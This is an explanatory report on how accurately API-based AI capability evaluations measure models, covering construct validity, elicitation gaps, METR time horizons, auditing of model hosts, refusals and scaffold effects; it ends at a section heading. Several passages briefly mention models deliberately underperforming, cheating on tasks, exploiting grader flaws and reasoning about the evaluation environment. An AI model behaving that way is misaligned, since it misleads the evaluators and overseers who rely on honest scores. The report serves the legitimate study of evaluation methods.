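# How accurate are AI capability evaluations run through an API with chosen prompts and scaffolds?

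## What would make a capability score accurate?

An AI capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions, not what it tends to do. The tasks range from school arithmetic to repairing a large computer program or breaking into a simulated network. Developers publish results when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and governments and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Developers run many of these tests in-house. Outside testers, such as universities, non-profits and other companies, mostly access the model through an API.

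An API (application programming interface) lets one computer program send requests to another. To test a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the tester's program sends text and a few settings to the developer's servers, which return the text the model generates. The model stays on those servers. The tester chooses the questions, the wording and the software that handles the replies.

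Evaluations run through an API usually involve "unsupervised access". This is a working label, not a standard term, for using a model through an API when nobody from the developer or an oversight body observes the run or controls its conditions. It is easy to confuse with autonomy, which concerns whether the AI system works without human help. A student who types one question at a time into an API has unsupervised access to a model that does nothing autonomous. If a government laboratory leaves an AI system to work alone for eight hours while its staff control the tools, record every step and check the grading, the system is autonomous but the test is supervised.

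### The parts of an evaluation

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, a well-known early example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, split it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering the word problems) and a metric (whether the answer exactly matches the key). To get a number out of it, a tester has to settle several further things:

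- the model version, because developers often offer several under similar names;
- the settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of each word;
- the prompt, meaning the instructions and any worked examples that the model receives;
- the scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a loop of actions, so that the model can run a command, read the result and choose the next step;
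- the token budget, or the amount of text the model may read and write before the run stops (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
- the grader, which may be an answer key, a set of software tests, a person or another AI model.

Changing the prompt, scaffold or tools can change the score even when the model stays the same. GSM8K's creators, for example, gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather build the calculator into the benchmark, since otherwise two testers can report different scores for the same model just because one of them supplied the tool. A statement like "Model X scored 60%" therefore describes the model together with its prompt, scaffold and tools, and readers can go wrong if they assume the score holds for a different setup.

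### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with their tests. Some tests can be checked against an outside result. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block-sorting test wants to know only whether it predicts their work. Anxiety and intelligence have no single result of that kind. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a postulated attribute a construct. They argued that a tester must support a claim about a construct with a set of connected predictions. If a test measures anxiety, its scores should rise with some things, be unrelated to others, and respond to certain experiments.

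For AI evaluations, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same set of scores can therefore support one conclusion but not another.

Two of their illustrations apply to AI almost unchanged. In the first, coaching raises pupils' marks. If their schoolwork also improves, the test has measured something real, but if only the marks improve, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. In the second, pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, so a low mark indicates something other than weak mathematics.

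*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) divides such failures into two kinds. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may also reflect things unrelated to the construct. In the second case, irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a history test requires advanced reading, and irrelevant easiness makes them too high, as when some candidates already know the passage in a comprehension test. For a language model, a strict answer format can make a test harder in this way, and answers that leaked into the training data can make it easier.

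Messick also warned that people will disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant if the construct is mathematical knowledge, but part of the construct if it is defined more broadly. The same dispute arises over a model that knows how to repair a program but handles the scaffold's editing tool badly. A researcher who wants to know what the model understands will consider skill with the tool irrelevant, while a firm that plans to use the tool will consider it part of the capability.

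Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from a score to the conclusion someone draws from it. His "interpretive argument" lists each inference, and a separate "validity argument" assesses whether those inferences hold. For an AI system, the reasoning might be that the model solved 60% of these tasks with this scaffold, so it would solve about 60% of similar tasks, so it would do about as well with other reasonable scaffolds, so it could do much of a programmer's job. Kane advised gathering evidence on the weakest inference, because testers otherwise tend to collect whatever evidence is most convenient. The first inference in this example is mostly a matter of statistics, but the later ones need different kinds of evidence, which a larger set of test questions will not provide.

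Few benchmark papers go that far. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They used keyword searches, an automated screen and manual checks to find 445 that introduced language-model benchmarks, which 29 experts then reviewed. Of these articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were for contested phenomena, such as "harmlessness", that have several competing meanings or no clear one. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

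These percentages are approximate. One main reviewer coded each article, and agreement was moderate on the 46 articles that two people reviewed (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The reviewers recorded whether authors had argued for validity, so a benchmark could still be good even if its authors never raised the subject. The figure for statistics is harder to excuse, since error bars take little work to add.

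### Three quantities a score may estimate

Much disagreement over whether a score is "right" comes from people who want it to estimate different things. There are at least three candidates.

Common-interface performance is what a model achieves when every model gets the same prompts, tools and budget. It is useful for comparing models. Ordinary-use performance is what people achieve with the model when they use the usual products and work as they normally do. It matters to employers and economists. Best obtainable performance is the most a user could achieve with the model given good engineers, custom tools and plenty of computing power. Someone assessing whether a criminal group could use a model to carry out a cyberattack needs to estimate this.

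Suppose we know the true results of an invented model, Larch, on a large pool of programming tasks. Larch solves 50% with the plain scaffold that a testing group gives every model, 60% in the coding product most customers use, and 80% when a skilled team has six months and a generous budget to improve its results.

The testing group's published score of 50% is exactly right as a measure of common-interface performance, but it is 10 points too low for ordinary use and 30 points too low for the best obtainable performance. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and the 30-point shortfall is the elicitation gap, the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. If a second group tunes its own scaffold for Larch and reports 78%, that score is close to the best obtainable but 18 points above what customers see. It also can't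 be fairly compared in a league table with the scores of models that ran on the plain scaffold.

The first two numbers could easily be in the opposite order, because real users write vague requests and give up early, and a product may be configured to save money. A laboratory score is therefore not consistently lower or higher than the score in ordinary use.

### Random and systematic error

Even with the target agreed, a score can miss it in two ways. One is random error, which comes from the chance selection of tasks and the randomness in the model's output. Its size is predictable. If Larch's true rate is 50% and the tester draws 100 independent tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and about 95% of such tests would land between 40% and 60%. With 10,000 tasks, the range narrows to 49–51%.

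Eight runs on one task give a tester much less information than single runs on eight different tasks, because a system that fails a task once will often fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed public data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one system on one task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the standard method estimates.

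Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction on every run. If the scaffold cuts off long outputs, Larch will lose marks on every long task. Over ten thousand tasks the error bars will be narrow, but the score will still be too low, because ordinary error bars reflect only random error. Messick's irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness are both systematic, so to find them evaluators have to change the setup or read what the model did.

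### Lower and upper bounds

A success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If a model finds a working attack on a piece of software, that shows it can do so with that scaffold and budget. A failure can have many causes besides lack of ability, such as a confusing prompt, a broken tool or a budget that ran out.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reviewed records of 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, in METR's own tests. They attributed half of the failures to the model abandoning the task too early. Among 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model, the most common cause, in 12 runs, was repeating actions that had already failed. Some of these runs might have succeeded with a scaffold that prompted the model to keep going or try something else, but the failures alone don't show whether they would have.

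So a fair score is normally a lower bound on the best obtainable performance, give or take random error. Larch's 50% shows that a determined user could get at least about 50% on such tasks, though ordinary users may do worse. An upper bound is much harder to establish, because testers would have to show that no better prompt, tool or budget would have helped much, and they can't try them all. A claim that a model cannot do a task is therefore only as strong as the evidence that someone competent tried hard to make it succeed.

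However, a success does not show the ability in question, and the lower bound no longer holds, if the model exploited a flaw in the grader, had seen the answer in training, or found it online during the test. Luck can have the same effect on a small scale. One of METR's shortest tasks is to identify which of four named files is a shell script, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

A single genuine success also doesn't show how often the model can repeat it. Bean and colleagues cite experiments by Phuong and colleagues in which the best results came from answers the model rarely generated, so the model could do the tasks but was unlikely to do them well on any one attempt. For that reason, METR attaches a probability to its best-known measure.

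### How a time horizon is fitted

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the model.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between about a second and about 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They then ran each agent (a model plus its scaffold) about eight times per task and marked each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, they chose a pass mark that represented human performance.

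Next they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that turns task length into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. For o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, h was about 110 minutes. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons across the models. If the factor for o3 was five, its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes, and it would have about a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task on the same curve.

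To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers resampled their data 10,000 times, drawing task families, then tasks, then runs. METR (2026) put the resulting ranges at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models, which were solving nearly every task in the set. Much of this error is shared across models, because an unusually easy batch of tasks lengthens every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the growth rate, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, more than any single model's horizon.

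METR's time horizon estimates something close to common-interface performance. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* records that most models ran on one METR scaffold, with slight changes for o1 and its preview version. The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks. On a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so the same task could count as short or long depending on who was timed.

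METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting a curve without assuming its shape. Their curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than a two-minute one. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The revised curve also predicted held-out results better. Yet when they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, instead of converting it to minutes, the points almost coincided with METR's published trend. The correction therefore weakens the evidence for rapid progress on these tasks less than it weakens the literal reading of "a 15-minute model".

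## What can an evaluator with only API access see and fix?

A capability score describes a named model, but a tester using a public API can't verify which model answered, because the API returns only text and billing information. The tester also can't control the filters around the model, the speed of the servers or which settings are available. Most of these unknowns lower scores, though a few can raise or lower them.

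### Which model is answering?

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Some developers publish them, as Meta does for its Llama models. Any company can then host the model and sell access to it, and customers see the same model name even if the host's version behaves differently. Hosting is expensive, so a host may quantise the weights, which means storing each number less precisely. This makes the model cheaper to run but may make it less capable. A host may also get a setting wrong or add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that makes the text traceable.

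Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how a customer could detect such changes. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the published weights, collects several completions from each, and counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If both sources run the same model, an API completion should resemble a reference completion about as closely as two reference completions resemble each other. The distance between the sources is

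D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are reference completions, b and b′ are API completions, k is the number of matching positions, and E is the average over many pairs. Suppose two completions from the same source match at 12 positions on average, while a reference completion and an API completion match at 9. D is then 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. If the models were identical, D would be zero apart from chance variation. The customer can measure this variation by comparing the reference copy with itself many times.

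In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation and watermarking, using about ten completions for each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, they used it to audit commercial APIs for four Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Of 31 endpoints (each one model at one host), 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed more from the published model than an entirely different model would have.

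At the 5% significance level used in the simulations, chance alone would flag only one or two of the 31 endpoints, so most of the 11 differences found were probably real. They don't show how many benchmark points a customer lost, since a watermark can change the wording of an answer without making it wrong. The test was also poor at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, so some of the other 20 endpoints may have differed too.

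A later paper, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025), considers a dishonest host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Its method needs just one API completion per prompt. The auditor ranks that completion among others from a local copy of the published model, typically 100, by how probable the text is under that model. If the API serves the published model, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that bunch together indicate that something has changed.

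Honest hosts also differ from each other, which makes substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest endpoints that each served one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. To avoid accusing honest hosts, an auditor has to tolerate all their legitimate configurations. Rival tests with that tolerance had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. *API-TAIL* instead looks for individual responses that are far more surprising than a typical sample from the claimed model, whatever the randomness setting.

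If 10% of calls go to a substitute model, the score on a test with one question per task barely changes. Suppose Larch, the invented model from the previous section, solves 50% of tasks and the substitute solves 30%. The mixture scores 48%, and the 2-point difference is too small to distinguish from random error on a 100-task test. The risk is much greater with a scaffold that calls the model 30 times per task. The chance that at least one of those calls goes to the substitute is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, and a single bad step can ruin a long task.

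Resellers add further doubt about which model an evaluator is testing. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes gateways that offer many developers' models at one address, and cites measurements of silent downgrades, model switches and billing discrepancies. It also cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass an identity test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", and reported undisclosed substitution and reduced capability. The sample may not represent the market, but some of the resellers in it had already been cited in academic papers.

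Testers can avoid resellers by paying the developer directly. But they then have no reference copy to compare the API against, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main models. Gao and colleagues' method can still compare an API's outputs today with its outputs last month, which would reveal an unannounced update but not which model the API served originally. An update can raise or lower a score, so if a tester runs one model in March and its rival in June, a change on the servers can look like a difference between the models. Running a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of a project costs little and can help detect such a change.

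A stricter check is possible when the host shares the random seed it used to sample the output. *DiFR* (2025) explains that generation is then nearly deterministic, so anyone with the weights can repeat it and compare the results closely. For a closed model, this requires the developer's help.

Even testers who work with the developer can measure the wrong version. Before OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR evaluated it over two weeks in November 2025. OpenAI supplied an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) on 4 November and another on 7 November, and confirmed on 11 November that the second was final. A day later it told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November. An ordinary customer has no such contact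 with the developer and might have published the earlier results.

### Refusals, hidden reasoning and failed calls

Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, and may add separate filters that block others. In a test of hacking or biology, a refusal usually counts as a failure. This is the right way to measure what ordinary customers can do with the product, but it underestimates the best obtainable performance, because an attacker may get around the safeguards or steal the weights.

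Suppose Larch could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 20, including 12 it could have solved. Its score is 48%. The tester can report that the score without refusals would be between 48% and 68%, since Larch might have failed all 20 refused tasks or solved them all. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 48 out of 80, or 60%, which is correct only because Larch refused easy and hard tasks in equal proportion. If it had refused the hardest tasks instead, leaving them out would have made the score too high.

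This only works if the refusals are visible. Instead of refusing openly, a model may give a vague answer that leaves out the dangerous step, and the grader will mark it as an ordinary mistake. Testing a version without safeguards would solve this directly, but a public API doesn't offer one.

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often withhold it or show customers only a summary. Hiding the reasoning doesn't change the score, but it makes the score harder to explain. A failed run may come from lack of ability, a misunderstood instruction or deliberate underperformance, and a successful run may come from a trick rather than the ability being tested. Without the reasoning, testers are more likely to leave both underestimates and overestimates of ability uncorrected.

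Some APIs also lack settings that a scaffold relies on. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an OpenAI API that had no option to request several alternative outputs in one call. The scaffold therefore used more tokens per action, and METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had allowed in any evaluation. If METR had kept a small budget designed for another API, the model could have run out of tokens for reasons unrelated to its ability.

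Rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send per minute, and timeouts, which cut off slow responses, also lower scores if the scaffold records a failed call as a wrong answer. These losses accumulate over long runs, as substitutions do. Timeouts most affect models that reason at length and tasks that require it, so they can change how models rank as well as their scores. Testers can fix most of this by logging each technical error and repeating the call. They have to repeat only the calls that failed for technical reasons, because repeating wrong answers would give the model extra attempts and inflate its score.

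A public API may also offer no way to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Testers then lack an elicitation method that an attacker with the weights would have, so the score again underestimates the best obtainable performance.

### What closer access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot audit a model properly. They can find failures by testing inputs, but they learn little about the causes or about inputs they haven't tested. With "white-box" access to the weights and internal calculations, auditors can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, study its components and fine-tune it. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

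A public API is often enough to show that a model can do a task. It provides much weaker evidence that a model cannot do a task, because the tester has to rule out refusals, poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance. Most safety decisions depend on what a model cannot do.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 is an example of access between a public API and work inside the company. METR still used an API, but OpenAI supplied several things that customers don't get:

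- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, meaning one without the usual safeguards;
- a version that displayed the raw chain of thought;
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex;
- answers to a questionnaire about risk.

This access deals with several of the problems above. Testers who have the model both with and without safeguards can run the same tasks on each version and measure how many points the safeguards lower the score. The raw reasoning helps them interpret strange results, and METR did observe the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. Some measurements were still unreliable. METR considered none of its time-horizon estimates robust, because they depended so heavily on how it treated cheating. Its view that the model was not far beyond its rivals was based partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

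An evaluator with only API access can fill some gaps in its knowledge by asking the developer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Such statements are useful because a developer knows things that prompting cannot reveal, but a reader who distrusts the developer gains little from them.

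Tests run through a public API also miss models that the public cannot use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. A developer's staff may work with a model for months before release, so even an accurate score for the best public model can understate the capabilities of the company's best internal model.

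METR had more internal access when it assessed Anthropic later in 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores and sample tasks for internal models, training-compute figures, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that four of the models were unreleased, one from 2022 and three that finished training between July and October 2026.

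METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That view is hard to defend when the internal models are included.

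The assessment also let METR check Anthropic's public claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the company's public August report with a private version and other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

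Access of this kind provides more information than an API, but the evaluator measures less of it directly. The benchmark scores behind the 1.9 figure came from Anthropic, which used its own version of a public index. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR also said its view of possible bottlenecks to further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator with half the data might have reached a different conclusion just as confidently.

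### Why developers limit access, and what evaluators give up

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company keeps some information from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives selected evaluators access similar to an employee's and lets them publish their conclusions. It began doing so with METR in October 2026.

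Each outside group with access is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) describes security incidents at METR itself. In March 2026 a researcher ran AI agents on a personal server, and a flaw in the dashboard silently disabled the login check. The server was open to the internet for several days, and an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models. Across the incidents it reviewed, METR found that some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle, though it believed the attackers had not reached it. Such incidents give developers a fair reason to hesitate before handing over weights, but they are a better reason to require secure premises and limited permissions than to refuse access.

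Evaluators accept restrictions in return for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the review concerned confidential material, and it said it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

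The terms for the *Frontier Risk Report* were looser, since the four companies had no right to approve the final text. But they could redact information about themselves or leave the project without public notice, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

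Dependence on developers for access is a bigger concern than dependence on their money. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR can operate without money from any single developer, but it can't assess a company's internal models if that company stops cooperating.

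The clearest loss is that other people cannot check the work. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that these redactions were made, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster.

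That may be a good reason, but the loss is still considerable. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might read it differently, but outsiders can't see it. Even within METR, the confidentiality policy described in METR (2026) limits information about non-public models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

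A tester using only a public API sees far less than one with deeper access. But if the tasks, prompts and scaffold are public, a sceptic with an account and enough money can rerun the test for as long as the developer keeps the model available.

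## How much do prompts and scaffolds change the score?

Outside testers choose the prompt and the scaffold, though they can't control the developer's servers. In some tests these choices hardly matter. Two well-built coding scaffolds, for example, usually give the same model scores within a few points of each other. In other tests, a different scaffold has raised a model's score by more than 25 points, and in one case by 80.

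### Prompt wording and format

Older models were very sensitive to how testers phrased a question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the early studies. One got different scores by changing only separators, capital letters and spacing. Another covered 20 models and 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test instances, and found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model scored highest. Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best.

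Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks, and found that much of the apparent prompt sensitivity came from two grading methods some testers used. One is strict text matching, which fails a correct answer if the wording is unexpected. The other is log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers and ignores what it would actually write.

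Recent results for leading models are mixed, but the effects are small. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a fixed answer format. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within 2 points across these conditions, but the leading models answered 97–99% of the questions correctly, so a better prompt could not have raised their scores much. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about 2%. A loss that small doesn't change the overall picture of what the model can do, but it can change the model's rank on a leaderboard where the top scores are close.

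Changing what the instructions ask for affects scores more than rewording them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. Under the benchmark's instruction not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the right information. The benchmark also required a blank reply when a model found nothing, but the scaffold's instructions were to reply anyway and mark the answer as a failure. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

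### How a scaffold works

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The loop works as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of tools and the format for requesting them.
2. The model writes some reasoning and requests an action, such as running the tests.
3. The scaffold finds the request in the model's text and carries it out, usually on an isolated computer.
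4. The scaffold adds the request and the result to a record of the run, and sends the record back to the model.
5. The model chooses its next action, and the loop continues until it submits an answer or reaches a limit.

The model has no memory between calls, so it can use only the parts of the earlier run that are sent again with the next call. The scaffold's designer has to decide what goes into that record and what to do when it outgrows the context window (the most text the model can take in at once).

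According to METR's February 2026 comparison of scaffolds, its Triframe scaffold adds several model calls before each action. One call suggests a strategy, several others then propose actions in parallel, and a further set compares and rates the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. The model can therefore discard a bad idea before acting on it, but each action uses more tokens.

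OpenAI's Codex is closer to ReAct, with a single loop and a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has one main loop, but the model can start subagents, which are separate loops that search the code or plan the next steps and then report back. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each company has tuned its product for its own models.

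Scaffolds add instructions and tool definitions to every step. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this added text at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source product OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

### ARC-AGI-3 under two scaffolds

The clearest example of a large scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and the rules by trial and error. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people needed. ARC Prize set the human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games.

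OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, and OpenAI suspected that the scaffold had lowered the score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two memory problems with the scaffold.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each action, and the official scaffold discarded this reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. If it worked out at move 10 that a blue tile rotates a wall but didn't put that in its notes, it had to work it out again at move 11. OpenAI switched to an API setting that keeps the reasoning in the record, as its own products do.

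The other problem appeared in long games, where the scaffold deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore lost its early observations as well as its reasoning. OpenAI replaced this deletion with compaction, in which a long conversation is summarised and the model continues from the summary. The model loses some detail but keeps the main things it has learned.

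On the public games, the two changes together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure. Both runs used the same weights, and neither change gave the model any information about the games.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and ran this comparison itself. But ARC Prize later found a larger effect with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on games it doesn't publish. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives results for two scaffolds. The "Standard harness" gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter harness" uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much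 the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
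| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results under each scaffold, and they come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. With the developer's memory features, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. Without them, it generally did better with more reasoning, probably because it had to reconstruct so much at every move. The exception is the bottom row, where it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, for unclear reasons. The scaffold with the memory features also cost less at every setting.

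ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes scores comparable across developers by giving every model the same interface. The harness also supplies all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that testing its models with a generic scaffold removes features they had in training and have in its products, and that the useful comparison is between models running with the settings customers use.

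Both scores are defensible: the lower one estimates performance through a common interface, and the higher one is closer to performance in ordinary use. But 62.7% is clearly too low as a measure of whether Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, because the model learned almost all of them once it could keep its own reasoning. The shortfall comes from a weakness in taking notes, which Messick would call irrelevant difficulty unless note-taking is part of the ability being tested. A common interface may also disadvantage some models, since a model trained to rely on retained reasoning could lose more under it than one that writes good notes.

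However, ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust custom scaffolds. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built scaffold, scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score came largely from strategies people had built into the scaffold. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no game-specific strategies, so the same objection doesn't apply to them.

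It applies less clearly to a third setup that ARC Prize tried, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra wrote its own programs to read the board, search for routes and check its predictions. The human testers had no such help, and ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows results from both main scaffolds, labeled separately.

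### Small differences in coding tests

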